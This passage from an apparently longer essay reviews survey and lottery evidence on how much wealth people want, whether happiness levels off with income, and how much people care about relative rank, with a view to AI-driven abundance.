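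The answers formed two clusters. *Most of us don't have a desire for unlimited wealth* (Reynolds, 2022) reports that choices peaked between $1 million and $10 million, and that very few people chose $1 billion but many chose $100 billion. If people's wants simply ranged from modest to huge, the number of people choosing each amount should have kept falling after the first peak. The second peak suggests that some people just saw no reason to turn money down, rather than estimating the cost of an ideal life.

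The people who chose $100 billion tended to be younger, to live in cities, and to value power, success and independence. They were more common in countries where people accept large differences in power and put the group before the individual. Indonesia, where 39% chose it, fits that pattern, but China, where 8% did, does not. Gender, education, social class and the country's wealth made no meaningful difference. People who chose $100 billion were more likely than others to say they would spend the money on social problems, but they didn't rate helping others as any more important, and most would still have spent the money on themselves, so altruism explains at most some of these choices.

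Some people in the survey chose a $10 million lottery prize over $100 billion at the same odds, which is strange because they could have kept $10 million of the larger prize and given the rest to charity. Someone who wanted nothing beyond what $10 million could buy, and who cared about nobody else, should have been indifferent between the two. Those who chose the smaller prize may have thought a billionaire's life would mean bodyguards and quarrelling heirs, disapproved of anyone being that rich, or not wanted to look greedy. Any of these reasons would lower a person's answer without showing that she had no use for the money. The lottery was also imaginary, so people gave up nothing by choosing a modest prize. Choosing $100 billion isn't conclusive either, since that sum is finite and the survey offered nothing larger.

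### Ten million dollars each

The limits that most people named are still very high. If the world's wealth is about $400 trillion, the average for eight billion people is about $50,000, and $10 million is 200 times that. Average wealth would take about 270 years to reach $10 million at 2% growth a year, or 29 years at Amodei's upper figure of 20%.

Bath Spa University's press statement *Who wants to be a billionaire?* (2022) calls these ideal sums "relatively moderate" and says that the richest person's fortune, then over $200 billion, could pay for the ideal lives of more than two hundred thousand people. That number is correct if each ideal life costs $1 million, but at $10 million each the fortune would pay for only about twenty thousand.

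The lottery also has only one winner. Much of what $10 million buys today is other people's time or a better house than other people can afford, and both would cost far more if everyone had $10 million. But some of the money would pay for things that robots might make cheaply, so an ideal life might cost less than it does now. The survey can't show which effect is larger, because respondents chose a sum of money without listing what it should buy.

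### Things wanted and things owned

Bain says that when the lottery study came out, economists told him he had overlooked better evidence in the work of the economist Richard Easterlin. Easterlin used American surveys in which interviewers handed people a card listing about two dozen things, such as a happy marriage and a vacation home. People said which were part of "the good life" for them personally, and then which they already had.

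In *Building a Better Theory of Well-Being*, Easterlin (2003) counted ten expensive consumer goods on the card, including a home, a car, foreign travel and a swimming pool. He compared the answers that people born in the same years gave in 1978 and 1994. The gap in the last column is the number of goods wanted minus the number owned.

| Age in 1978, then in 1994 | Goods owned | Goods wanted | Gap |
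|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29, then 30–44 | 1.7 → 3.1 | 4.4 → 5.6 | 2.7 → 2.5 |
| 30–44, then 45–59 | 2.5 → 3.2 | 4.3 → 5.4 | 1.8 → 2.2 |
| 45–59, then 60 and over | 3.0 → 3.2 | 4.4 → 5.0 | 1.4 → 1.8 |

Over the sixteen years, the number of goods people had rose by 0.8 on average, and the number they wanted rose by 1.0. In the youngest group, the share who counted a vacation home as part of the good life rose from 26% to 47%, though only 3% had one by the end. Easterlin concluded that as people satisfy old material wants, new ones arise to about the same extent. In a 2021 book quoted by Bain, he wrote that as incomes rise "the gap of unfulfilled wants remains the same".

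The table gives some reason to doubt his explanation. In 1978 the three age groups owned different numbers of goods but wanted almost exactly the same number. By 1994 the oldest group had acquired only 0.2 more goods, yet wanted 0.6 more. So getting things can't be the only reason people came to want more. Something else, such as falling prices, richer neighbours or more advertising, was probably raising everyone's wants during those years.

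In *Are people's economic wants insatiable?*, Bain and Bongiorno (2024) reanalysed the same series of surveys with all 11,865 respondents. Bain complains that Easterlin used selected subsets of the data, often used education as a proxy for income although people had reported their incomes, and treated some statistically insignificant results as real. In the full data, about a third of people already had every one of the ten goods they wanted, and people with higher incomes had fewer unmet wants on average. Only about half wanted "a lot of money", or a job that paid much more than average.

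This is good evidence against the textbook claim that everybody always wants more. It is weaker evidence against *Income and Happiness* (Easterlin, 2001), which argued that people start adult life with similar material wants whatever their income, and that their wants then grow as their incomes do. The evidence compares richer people with poorer ones, while Easterlin's claim is about what happens as incomes grow. He expected the rich to have fewer unmet wants at any one time, because people who start with similar wants come closer to meeting them if they earn more.

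*Aspirations, Attainments, and Satisfaction* (Plagnol and Easterlin, 2008) studied nine of these surveys from 1978 to 2003 and found both patterns. Better-educated people wanted slightly more goods than others did, but the difference in what they owned was larger, so they had a smaller gap between what they wanted and what they owned. Later generations also owned more than earlier ones had at the same age, but their wants had grown by even more, so their gap was larger. Comparing rich and poor can't explain this difference between generations.

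Some journal reviewers rejected the reanalysis because ten goods don't cover everything a person might want. Bain calls this a double standard, since nobody had raised the same objection to Easterlin's work. But a short list is a bigger problem for Bain and Bongiorno, because it can easily miss wants. A man with an old Ford who longs for a Mercedes counts as satisfied because he has "a car", and so does a woman who wants only a yacht, because yachts aren't on the list. A short list is less likely to create wants, although a card that mentions swimming pools might make someone want one.

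Easterlin's data also include a want that hardly grew as people fulfilled it, the desire for children. Among people who wanted children, the youngest group had an average of 1.0 in 1978 and 2.0 in 1994, while the number they wanted rose only from 2.3 to 2.4.

In the same paper, Easterlin cites work by the sociologist Lee Rainwater on polls that asked Americans how much income a family of four needed to get along. Rainwater found that the answer rose in proportion to actual income over 36 years. An earlier analysis of a 14-year period had found that it rose only about 60% as fast as income. People may have become harder to please, or getting along may have become more expensive, for example because families needed a car once shops had moved out of walking distance.

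If the sum people wanted for an *ideal* life also rose in proportion to income, people in a country ten times as rich should have chosen a lottery one step higher. Bain and Bongiorno found no such relationship between a country's economic development and the lottery people chose. Perhaps people judge what is enough to get by from their neighbours, but get their idea of an ideal life from films and television, which show much the same mansions everywhere. In that case the ideal sum could still rise as the people on television got richer.

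### Happiness, health and long life

Money is only a means, so people might want a limited amount of it but as much as possible of what they want it for. Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018) tested this in *How much is enough in a perfect world?* by asking 2,392 people in nine countries and regions, and then more than 5,600 in 27, how much happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem they would choose for themselves on a scale from 0 to 100.

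Average answers mostly fell between 70 and 80. In the first study, more than a third of people chose perfect health, but fewer than one in ten chose the maximum for happiness. When asked what IQ they would choose, people answered about 123 on average. An IQ of 100 is average, and the diagram people were shown marked 160 as exceptionally gifted.

When people were asked how long they would like to live if they aged normally, the median answer was 90 years. With a pill that kept them young for ever, the median rose to only 120, and 29% wanted to live for ever. Fewer than half of the philosophers in the 2020 survey chose immortality, so the two groups' views on this are fairly similar.

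Hornsey and colleagues expected people to have more moderate ideals in places shaped by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism and similar traditions, such as China, India and Japan, because these traditions treat good and bad as interconnected. In the first study, people in these places averaged 74 on the 100-point scale, and people elsewhere averaged 80. The median lifespan they chose with the pill was 100 years, compared with 150 elsewhere. People from some East Asian countries tend to avoid the ends of any scale, but that can't explain the difference in lifespans, because people wrote in their own numbers.

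Using later data from 61 countries, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) argue in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living* that wanting the greatest possible happiness is typical of Western, educated, industrial, rich and democratic societies. They suggest that people elsewhere may put more weight on meaning, harmony or spirituality. If so, a person who wants only moderate happiness may want more of something the question didn't cover, and doesn't necessarily want less from life.

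The wording of the happiness question raises a similar doubt, because the top of the scale was "only happiness, no sadness ever". Someone could refuse that because she would want to grieve when her mother died, and still think there was no limit to how good her life could be. These answers are therefore weak evidence about whether well-being has a ceiling, though they suggest that few people want the endless bliss that some philosophers advocate.

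The lifespan answers are easier to interpret but harder to trust, because almost nobody has lived to 120 and nobody has done so with a young body. A man who says today that he wants to live to 120 might want another decade if he reaches 119 in perfect health. That wouldn't be inconsistent, since people often want to continue things they never planned to do for long.

### The fifteen-hour week

Working hours offer evidence from people's behavior rather than their survey answers. In the late nineteenth century, the average worker in countries that are now rich worked between 2,700 and 3,500 hours a year, according to Our World in Data (2024). Recent figures are between 1,300 and 1,800, or 25 to 35 hours a week averaged over the whole year. People now work shorter days, fewer days a week and fewer weeks a year.

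Living standards in these countries have roughly reached the level Keynes forecast, but people still work about twice the fifteen hours a week he imagined.

The comparison is rough. Our World in Data's *Annual working hours per worker* (2025) combines two sources. The figures up to 1938 cover full-time production workers outside farming, while those from 1950 on cover everyone with a job, including part-timers, so the data probably exaggerate the fall in hours. Hours per worker also leave out the years people spend in education and retirement. Someone who works thirty hours a week for forty of her sixty adult years averages twenty hours a week over those sixty years, which is closer to Keynes's forecast.

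Suppose that in an imaginary rich country, output per hour has risen ninefold since 1930 and the working week has fallen from 45 hours to 30. A worker there consumes six times as much as her great-grandmother did. She could consume three times as much by working 15 hours a week, or the same amount by working 5. There are at least four explanations for why she doesn't work less, and they have different implications for abundance.

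**Income effects.** Higher pay lets people afford more free time, but, as noted earlier, they take it only if their utility flattens faster than a logarithm. Hours fell by a third in the example, so the worker's utility must flatten slightly faster than a logarithm. One curve that fits is u = 1 − c^(−0.23), which has a ceiling at 1, where c is consumption and equals 1 in 1930. On this curve, the sixfold rise in consumption has taken the worker about a third of the way from her great-grandmother's utility to the ceiling. Getting 90% of the way would take more than 20,000 times the consumption of 1930. The fall in hours is therefore consistent with a ceiling, but a very distant one. This inference is fragile, because if laws and unions shortened the week and workers would otherwise have stayed at 45 hours, the curve that fits is the logarithm, which has no ceiling.

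**New goods.** Five hours' work a week would not buy a 1930 standard of living plus antibiotics, a phone and air travel. If Trammell is right that new goods keep extra income valuable, people will keep working as long as new goods keep appearing. We can't tell how much people want these goods from how few live on five hours' pay, because hardly any employers offer a five-hour week and rents are higher than in 1930.

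**Inequality.** Output per head can rise sixfold while a typical worker's pay rises much less, if most of the gains go to people at the top. Such a worker never had the choice that Keynes described. Frank's arms race could also have kept people at work even if their pay had risen as fast as output. Under either explanation, workers' wants for goods themselves could be quite limited.

**Pleasure in work.** Some people like their jobs, or would be bored or lonely without them. Their working hours are weak evidence of how many goods they want, and they might keep working even if machines made the pay unnecessary.

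Differences in working hours among rich countries suggest that wants only partly explain how much people work. Someone who works 1,800 hours a year works over twelve more forty-hour weeks than someone who works 1,300. People in countries with similar technology are unlikely to differ that much by nature in how much they want, so laws, taxes and customs probably matter a great deal.

Working hours also don't show whether people's wants are limited if those people are still far below the limit. Suppose one woman's wants end at $10 million, another's never end, and each can save $50,000 a year. Ignoring interest, the first woman needs 200 years to reach her limit, so both have the same reason to work throughout their careers. It is therefore quite possible that most people answered the lottery question truthfully and will still behave as though they wanted ever more.

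### A better test

A more informative study would follow people who have passed the limit they named. Some winners of real lotteries will have done so, and losers make a natural comparison group because they differ from winners mainly in luck. Researchers could ask many players before the draw how much money they would want in an ideal life and what they would buy with it, then ask winners and losers again after one, five and fifteen years.

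If wants are limited, lottery winners should name roughly the same ideal sum after winning as before, and those who have more than that should lose interest in getting richer. If wants grow with possessions, the ideal sum should rise with winners' wealth. Because prizes differ in size, researchers could also measure how fast it rises. A large enough fortune would reach the ideal sum if that sum only doubled with each tenfold increase in wealth, but no fortune would if the sum also rose tenfold.

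Researchers could ask lottery winners who kept their jobs whether they would do the same work without pay, to separate pleasure in work from the desire for pay. Researchers could also tell half of the players to imagine that everyone in the country would receive the same prize, to find out how much of the ideal sum reflects a wish to be richer than other people.

To test the effect of new goods, researchers could divide each person's unmet wants after fifteen years into things that were on sale at the start and things that weren't. If winners had bought everything on their first list and wanted only recent inventions, that would support Trammell's account. If they wanted bigger versions of what they already owned, that would support Easterlin's.

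Even this study would be about people who became rich while their neighbours didn't. A town where every resident received an equal and very large share of a windfall, such as oil royalties, would be closer to abundance. Its residents couldn't all outbid each other for the best house, but they could still hire outsiders to cook and clean for them, which nobody could do if the whole world had received the same windfall.

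## Evidence on whether happiness levels off with income

People can be wrong about what would make them happy, so the sums they name for an ideal life are only indirect evidence of how much the money would help them. For half a century, researchers have also asked people with different incomes how happy they are, and for most of that time they have disagreed about whether happiness stops rising at some income.

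### Satisfaction and feelings

Surveys of happiness measure two different things. *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being* (Kahneman and Deaton, 2010) calls them life evaluation and emotional well-being. Life evaluation is how people judge their life when they think about it. Pollsters often measure it by asking people to place their life on an imaginary ladder from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best. Emotional well-being is how often and how strongly people feel emotions such as joy, stress and sadness from day to day.

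People who rate their lives more highly don't always feel happier. In Kahneman and Deaton's American data, college graduates placed themselves higher on the life-evaluation ladder than similar people without degrees, but they reported hardly any more happiness and somewhat more stress.

Most researchers now plot both measures against the logarithm of income. If the result is a straight line, going from $25,000 to $50,000 a year comes with the same increase in the measure as going from $100,000 to $200,000 (example from Medical Xpress, 2021). If we plot the same numbers against dollars, the curve bends so sharply that it is easy to mistake for flat. Kahneman and Deaton think this is how many people came to believe that money stops mattering in rich countries.

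### The Easterlin paradox

In 1974 Richard Easterlin found that within any country, richer people say they are happier than poorer people do, but that the link between average income and average happiness across countries was ambiguous. Decades of growth in the United States had also produced no clear rise in happiness. He concluded that "raising the incomes of all does not increase the happiness of all", because people judge what they have against what is normal in their society. The economist Richard Layard later suggested that income stops mattering to a country's happiness above about $15,000 per person.

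*Economic Growth and Subjective Well-Being* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2008) argues against Easterlin's view, which implies that abundance would do little for average happiness. Stevenson and Wolfers used the large international surveys that had appeared since 1974, including the World Values Survey and the Gallup World Poll, to plot happiness against the logarithm of income. They compared rich and poor people in the same country, rich and poor countries, and the same country at different times. The slope was about the same in all three comparisons, and they found no income at which it went flat.

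They think earlier researchers mistook a lack of evidence for evidence that there was no link. The first studies covered a handful of countries, often with similar incomes, and the surveys that ran for decades had changed along the way. In one American survey, small changes in the order of the questions had a large effect on how happy people said they were. Such changes could hide the effect of economic growth, because growth is slow. At 2% a year, income takes 35 years to double. If a doubling adds 0.3 to 0.9 points on a ten-point scale, roughly the range of the estimates below, a decade of growth adds only 0.1 to 0.3 points.

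Stevenson and Wolfers admit that their estimate of change over time is very uncertain, and this part of the dispute has continued. The latest contribution, *Economic development and emotional well-being* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling, 2026), used answers from 177,948 people in 33 European countries, collected in four waves between 2006 and 2023. A country with twice another's output per person scored 0.93 points higher on life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10, and 0.61 points higher on a measure of feelings over the past week. When a country's own output rose or fell, its scores moved nearly as much as the comparison between countries would predict.

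This is the best evidence so far that growth goes with better feelings as well as higher satisfaction. But those seventeen years included a financial crisis and a pandemic, so the result partly reflects people feeling worse in recessions, which Easterlin never denied. In several rich countries, including Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, there was no link over time or a slightly negative one. Fors Connolly and colleagues also cite a study by Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor, who found no significant link between long-run growth and happiness in ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018. Easterlin and O'Connor attributed the differences between countries mainly to how generous each welfare state was.

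The United States is still a difficult case for Stevenson. *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, her chapter for the National Bureau of Economic Research, shows that the share of Americans who call themselves "not too happy" has grown since the early 1990s, while the share who are "very happy" has fallen. She suggests that this is because most of the income gains went to people who were already rich, and because Americans became lonelier. The average time they spent with friends fell from 60 minutes a day in 2003 to 20 minutes in 2020. These explanations are reasonable, but they also mean that thirty years of growth in a very rich country was not enough to make people happier.

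People in richer countries clearly report better lives, which contradicts half of the paradox. It is still unclear whether a country that is already rich becomes happier over several decades of growth.

### The $75,000 plateau

Kahneman and Deaton analyzed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of Americans in 2008 and 2009. Scores on the ladder kept rising with income as far as the data went, but feelings stopped improving. Gallup measured feelings by asking people whether they had experienced happiness, enjoyment, worry, sadness and so on during a lot of the previous day. People in households with more than $120,000 a year did no better on these questions than people in households with $90,000 to $120,000, although they scored 0.23 points higher on the ladder. Feelings must therefore have stopped improving somewhere below $90,000. The paper's famous figure of $75,000 is the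 midpoint of the next bracket down.

In *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, Killingsworth (2021) found no plateau in well-being as income rose. His phone app asked 33,391 employed American adults "How do you feel right now?" at random moments, and they answered on a sliding scale from very bad to very good. Across 1.7 million answers, the slope of well-being against log income was 0.109 up to $80,000 and 0.110 above it.

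Killingsworth suspected that the earlier plateau came from the yes-or-no questions, because someone who has already said yes to happiness, enjoyment and smiling can't report any improvement. In the studies that found a plateau, over 70% of the poorest group's answers about positive feelings were at the maximum, as were well above 80% of the answers from people with high incomes. On his sliding scale, only 5.5% of answers were at the top.

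Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed the app data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as referee. Their paper, *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023), compares the Gallup questions to a memory test that nearly every healthy person passes. A doctor can use such a test to judge how severe someone's dementia is, but not to distinguish a good memory from a brilliant one. On this view, Kahneman and Deaton had measured unhappiness while believing that they were measuring happiness. If so, the plateau might be real for unhappy people, so the three researchers looked for it there. The table shows how steeply happiness rose with log income at four points in the lower part of the happiness distribution.

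| Position in the happiness distribution | Slope up to $100,000 | Slope above $100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5th percentile (least happy) | 2.34 | 0.25 |
| 15th percentile | 1.90 | 0.34 |
| 25th percentile | 1.52 | 1.12 |
| 35th percentile | 1.26 | 1.21 |

Among the least happy 15 to 20%, happiness rose quickly with income up to $100,000 and then hardly at all. Killingsworth and colleagues suggest that money can't do much about the miseries that remain at that point, such as heartbreak, bereavement and depression. Among the happiest 30%, happiness rose faster above $100,000. Average happiness rose in a straight line partly because these two bends cancelled out.

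Even this smaller plateau may not exist. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, points out that Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 threshold from the 2010 paper and adjusted it for inflation, rather than estimating it from the app data. They then fitted separate lines to the data below and above it. The two lines don't meet, so the fit implies that unhappy people suddenly become happier on reaching $100,000, which is implausible. When Arslan estimated the shape from the data, a curve did not fit clearly better than a straight line. If there was any flattening, it came after $200,000, where there were few people.

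The effect of income on happiness is small, whether or not it levels off. The typical person with a household income of $250,000 scored about five points higher, out of 100, than the typical person with $15,000. In the Gallup data, a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much to people's feelings as having a headache. An effect this small is easy to miss, and *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness* cites analyses of time-use surveys in the United States and Germany that found no link between income and daily happiness.

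### Millionaires

Killingsworth told Nautilus that his data were good up to about $500,000 a year (*Does more money make us happier?*, 2023). Most surveys have good data only up to much lower incomes. Donnelly, Zheng and colleagues note that fewer than 1% of households in a large German survey had incomes above its top bracket of $120,000, and the survey didn't divide that group any further.

Killingsworth's *Money and Happiness* (2024) compared 33,269 Americans of ordinary and high income with two groups of rich people whom other researchers had surveyed: 2,129 millionaires from around the world and 49 people from the Forbes list of the richest Americans. According to BNN Bloomberg's *You Can Never Have Too Much Money, Happiness Researcher Finds* (2024), people with incomes of $15,000 to $30,000 a year averaged just above 4 out of 7 for life satisfaction, people with about $100,000 averaged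 4.6, and the rich averaged between 5.5 and 6. The rich were much more satisfied than even people who earned more than $500,000. The gap in satisfaction between rich and middle-income people was nearly three times the gap between middle-income and poor people.

These differences are much bigger than the five points in 100 from the app study, partly because the range of wealth is much wider. But Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Money Buy Happiness for Millionaires?* points out that the rich groups answered only a question about satisfaction, so nobody knows whether they also feel better from moment to moment. Forty-nine people is a very small sample, and rich people who agree to take a happiness survey may not be typical.

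The rich also score higher than the trend at lower incomes predicts. A logarithmic line through the two lower averages rises by a little over 0.2 points per doubling of income, so it doesn't reach the rich group's average of 5.75 until an income of roughly $3 million a year. A fortune of a few million dollars produces far less than that. Either owning wealth does more for people than the income it produces, or something else about these people, such as their health, their temperament or the success that made them rich, accounts for much of the difference.

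### Lottery winners

Comparing rich and poor people can't show that money causes happiness, because cheerful people may earn more and illness can make someone both poor and miserable. Lotteries come much closer to an experiment. For *Long-Run Effects of Lottery Wealth on Psychological Well-Being*, Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) received survey answers from 3,362 lottery players in Sweden who had won $277 million in total. In one lottery, they compared each big winner with four non-winners of the same sex and age who held the same number of tickets. In another, winners went on a television show where a second draw set their prize, so the researchers compared those who drew large and small amounts. Players answered the survey 5 to 22 years after the draw, and its cover letter didn't mention lotteries. The researchers published their analysis plan before they saw any answers.

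The table shows what each $100,000 did. A standard deviation is a measure of how much people's answers normally differ.

| Outcome | Effect per $100,000, in standard deviations | Clearly different from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction with finances | 0.067 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with life overall | 0.037 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.016 | No |
| Mental health | 0.013 | No |

A $100,000 prize raised life satisfaction by 0.037 standard deviations, or about 0.07 points on the scale from 0 to 10. That prize is only about 7% of what a typical household in the study could expect to receive over the rest of the players' lives. If satisfaction rises with the logarithm of income, this implies a gain of about 0.7 points for each doubling of income. Lindqvist and colleagues also treated the prizes as yearly incomes and compared the effect of winning with the differences between people who already had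 different incomes. For life satisfaction, the two were about the same size, which suggests that money causes most of the difference between richer and poorer people. For happiness and mental health, the effect of winning was only about a third as large as the difference.

The study is also the best available test of adaptation, the idea that people get used to a higher income until it no longer makes them happier. Kahneman and Deaton expected adaptation to make the pleasure of a raise brief. In the study, people who won in the 1990s were more satisfied in 2016 than people who won almost nothing, so adaptation was not complete. The effect was no weaker for early winners than for later ones. Earlier work on the same players found that winners spent the money slowly, over more than a decade, and cut their working hours only a little.

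But everyone in the study had won at least five years before. If winning brings joy that fades within two years, this survey would have missed it, and the small effect on happiness could be what was left. Most of the gain in life satisfaction seems to come from greater satisfaction with money. When the researchers held financial satisfaction constant, the effect shrank by 73%. So the winners had fewer worries about money, or were pleased to have it, while their friendships, health and homes satisfied them about as much as before.

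Only eight respondents had won more than $1 million, so the study provides a lot of evidence about the effects of a few hundred thousand dollars on Swedes, but very little about the effects of a hundred times as much.

### Where the scale ends

At Amodei's upper figure of 20% growth a year, incomes would rise a thousandfold in 38 years. The next table extends the logarithmic line to higher incomes, assuming it still holds there. It starts from 6.76, the average American score on the ladder in Kahneman and Deaton's data. The middle column uses their estimate that a fourfold difference in income between Americans goes with a difference of 0.64 points, or 0.32 per doubling, after allowing for differences such as education and health. The last column uses the difference between rich and poor European countries, which is 0.93 points per doubling.

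| Rise in income | At 0.32 points per doubling | At 0.93 points per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 7.8 | 9.8 |
| 100 times | 8.9 | 12.9 |
| 1,000 times | 9.9 | 16.0 |

The ladder stops at 10, so two of these figures are impossible. The 9.9 is barely more believable, since almost everyone would have to rate their life the best possible, even people widowed that week. People's answers therefore have to level off before that point, whether or not their happiness does.

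Because their scale ends at 10, these surveys can't show whether happiness is bounded. Even if someone's happiness grew without limit, their answers could level off, rising by smaller and smaller amounts without ever reaching 10. The top of the ladder can also move, because it stands for the best life possible for the person answering, which in 1836 didn't include antibiotics. If inventions keep raising the top, people's lives could keep improving while they always put themselves on the seventh step.

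We also don't know that the steps on the answer scale are equal. Going from 7 to 8 might be a bigger improvement than going from 4 to 5. Lindqvist and colleagues checked whether unequal steps could make the lottery effect disappear, and found that only an extreme weighting of the least satisfied people would do it. So we can be fairly confident that money makes people more satisfied. We can be less sure of the curve's shape, because a line that is straight on the answer scale will bend if the steps are unequal.

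The line also predicts poorly when we extend it to lower incomes. *High life satisfaction reported among small-scale societies with low incomes* covers 2,966 people at 19 sites around the world, most with cash incomes under $1,000 a year per person. Their average life satisfaction was 6.8 out of 10, and at four sites it was above 8. For an income fifty times lower than the American average, the shallower line predicts a score of about 5 and the steeper one about 1.5. People who hunt, farm and build for themselves have more than their cash income suggests, and they may use the scale differently. Even so, the line for countries would not have led anyone to expect those answers, and a thousandfold rise in income would take us much further from the data than a fiftyfold fall.

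### Income from machines

In her chapter, Stevenson expects large income gains from AI to make people happier if the gains are widely shared. She sees no point so far at which extra income stops helping, though she adds that this doesn't rule one out in the future.

The logarithmic relationship between income and happiness is also why Stevenson cares so much about distribution. Suppose ten people have one unit of income each, and total income rises tenfold. If they share it equally, each person's income doubles 3.3 times. If one person takes all the growth, his income rises from 1 unit to 91, or 6.5 doublings, and the average across the ten people is only 0.65. The same economic growth then produces a fifth of the gain in happiness. Stevenson notes that something like this happened in Britain between 1760 and 1840, when output per head rose and wages hardly moved.

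Income that people don't have to work for may do them more good than a raise. Knowledge at Wharton's *More Money Makes People Happier, but Not at Work* describes a newer study in which Killingsworth used 1.8 million app reports from nearly 30,000 employed Americans. People with higher pay were happier outside work but not at work, where they were slightly less happy across most of the pay range, perhaps because well-paid jobs bring longer hours and more stress. Income from someone else in the household, such as a spouse, was associated with greater happiness in both settings. A "universal high income" would likewise not depend on the recipient's own work. But unless people felt secure that it would continue, it wouldn't bring the sense of control over their lives that statistically accounted for about three quarters of the link between income and feelings in Killingsworth's 2021 study.

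Stevenson is less hopeful about meaning, which some theories of well-being count separately from happiness. When Gallup asked people in 132 countries whether their lives had an important purpose or meaning, people in poor countries were more likely to say yes. Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener found that this difference disappears once religion is taken into account, so wealth probably doesn't reduce meaning, but it doesn't seem to increase it either. In a Japanese government survey, *ikigai*, roughly what makes life worth living, was only weakly linked to income. People who volunteered and took part in their communities reported much more of it, and they would have more time for both if machines did their jobs.

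## Evidence on how much people care about rank

Happiness rises with income. This may be because of what money buys, or because richer people have more than the people around them. Growth can give everyone more goods but can't raise everyone's rank, so the value of abundance depends on how much each reason contributes.

### The relative share

We can state the question exactly using the earlier model of overwork, in which a person's utility from consumption is ln c + a ln(c / average c). If only one person's income rises, both terms rise for that person, but if everyone's income rises by the same factor, only the first does. The fraction of the solo utility gain that disappears when everyone else gains too is a/(1 + a), which we can call the relative share.

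The table shows how much one person's income would have to rise, with everyone else's unchanged, to do that person as much good as everyone becoming a thousand times richer.

| Relative share | Equivalent rise for one person alone |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 times |
| One third | 100 times |
| One half | 32 times |
| Nine tenths | 2 times |
| 1 | No rise at all |

Even if nine tenths of the benefit of income depends on how it compares with other people's, abundance does people as much good as doubling their income while their neighbours' incomes stay the same. But this holds only if utility from goods keeps rising logarithmically.

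### Choices between imagined worlds

Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better*, surveyed 257 staff and students at the Harvard School of Public Health. In one question, respondents chose between earning $50,000 while others earn $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earn $200,000, with prices the same in both cases. About half chose the lower income.

An even split suggests that the typical respondent's relative share was about a third, so most of the value of their income would survive if everyone got richer. The result therefore doesn't show that rank matters more than money, though people often cite it as proof of that. In the model, moving to the richer world adds ln 2 because the person's own income doubles, and subtracts 2*a* ln 2 because they fall from twice the average income to half of it. They therefore prefer the poorer world if *a* is above 0.5, which is a relative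 share of one third.

The answers depended heavily on the good. According to *Mea Culpa*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the things people most wanted to have more of than others, and vacation time came last. In a second survey by Solnick and Hemenway, published in 2005, health and safety were among the things people compared least. Grolleau and Saïd (2008) reported mostly similar results from France in *Do You Prefer Having More or More than Others*. These findings are encouraging for the idea that abundance can satisfy people, since medicine and free time are two of the things robots seem most likely to provide. Looks and intelligence also help people compete for partners and jobs, so people may want more of them than others have for reasons other than vanity.

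In a 2005 study, respondents made more positional choices about public goods, such as neighbourhood playgrounds, than about private ones. This is hard to reconcile with Veblen's idea that people consume to show off. Respondents may have cared how their town compared with other towns, or found the questions confusing.

Solnick later presented research that the University of Vermont summed up as people wanting to be "just ahead of the Joneses". Someone who wants this could be satisfied with much less than a fortune, but two neighbours who each want to be just ahead of the other can't both be satisfied.

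All these choices were hypothetical. A respondent might also doubt that prices would be the same in a world where everyone else earned eight times as much, and choose the poorer world to avoid being outbid for a house.

### Neighbours

Real differences between neighbourhoods suggest a much larger relative share. Luttmer (2005), in *Neighbors as Negatives*, matched Americans' survey answers to average earnings in their local area, which typically had more than 100,000 residents. Among people with the same income, those whose neighbours earned more said they were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings was associated with about the same drop in happiness as a similar fall in the person's own income. In the model, that means a relative share close to 1.

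People choose where to live, so the residents of rich areas might have been less happy anyway. Luttmer could partly check this because the survey covered the same people twice, several years apart, and he concluded that it didn't explain the result. Higher rents are another possible explanation. Where neighbours earn more, the same salary buys a smaller home, which would make people worse off even if they never compared themselves with anyone. But rents also hurt people who keep to themselves, so they don't explain why the effect was stronger among people who spent more time with their neighbours.

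The Dutch Postcode Lottery comes closer to an experiment. Every week it picks a postal code at random and gives cash and a new BMW to the residents who bought tickets. According to *The Own and Social Effects of an Unexpected Income Shock* (Kuhn, Kooreman and colleagues, 2008), about a third of the roughly 19 households in a typical winning code receive prizes worth eight months' income on average, while their neighbours get nothing. The paper found that the neighbours were no less happy six months later.

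This seems to contradict Luttmer, but the winners were no happier either. If a survey can't detect the effect of eight months' income on the family that receives it, we shouldn't expect it to detect the effect on the family next door. The prize also barely changed anyone's long-term position, since eight months' income is about 2% of what a household earns in thirty years.

The neighbours did spend more on cars and on renovating the outside of their homes, both of which other people can see. A later version of the paper, *The Effects of Lottery Prizes on Winners and their Neighbors* (2010), found that among people who hadn't entered the lottery, those living next door to winners had significantly higher car consumption. Rivalry is the obvious explanation, though some of them may just have seen a car they liked. If it was rivalry, then people can compete over cars without becoming measurably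 less happy.

### Colleagues' pay

Researchers can also change what people know about each other's pay without changing anyone's income. In March 2008 the *Sacramento Bee* put the salaries of California's public employees in a searchable online database. Card, Mas and colleagues (2012), in *Inequality at Work*, emailed a random selection of University of California employees about the site and then surveyed employees about their jobs. The email raised the share who had used the site from 19% to almost 50%. At the Los Angeles campus, 87% of the people it prompted to look checked the pay of colleagues in their own department, while about a quarter looked up prominent employees. People seem to care more about their immediate colleagues' pay than about pay at the top of the university.

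The email made people less satisfied if they earned less than the median for their department and type of job. Their score on a satisfaction index fell by a tenth of a standard deviation, and the share who said they were very likely to look for a new job rose by 4.3 percentage points, or about a fifth. The effect occurred mainly in the lowest-paid quarter of each department. People paid above the median showed no clear change.

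About 28 of every 100 people who got the email used the site because of it. If the email affected nobody else, its average effect on those 28 was about 3.6 times the average across everyone who got it, or roughly a third of a standard deviation.

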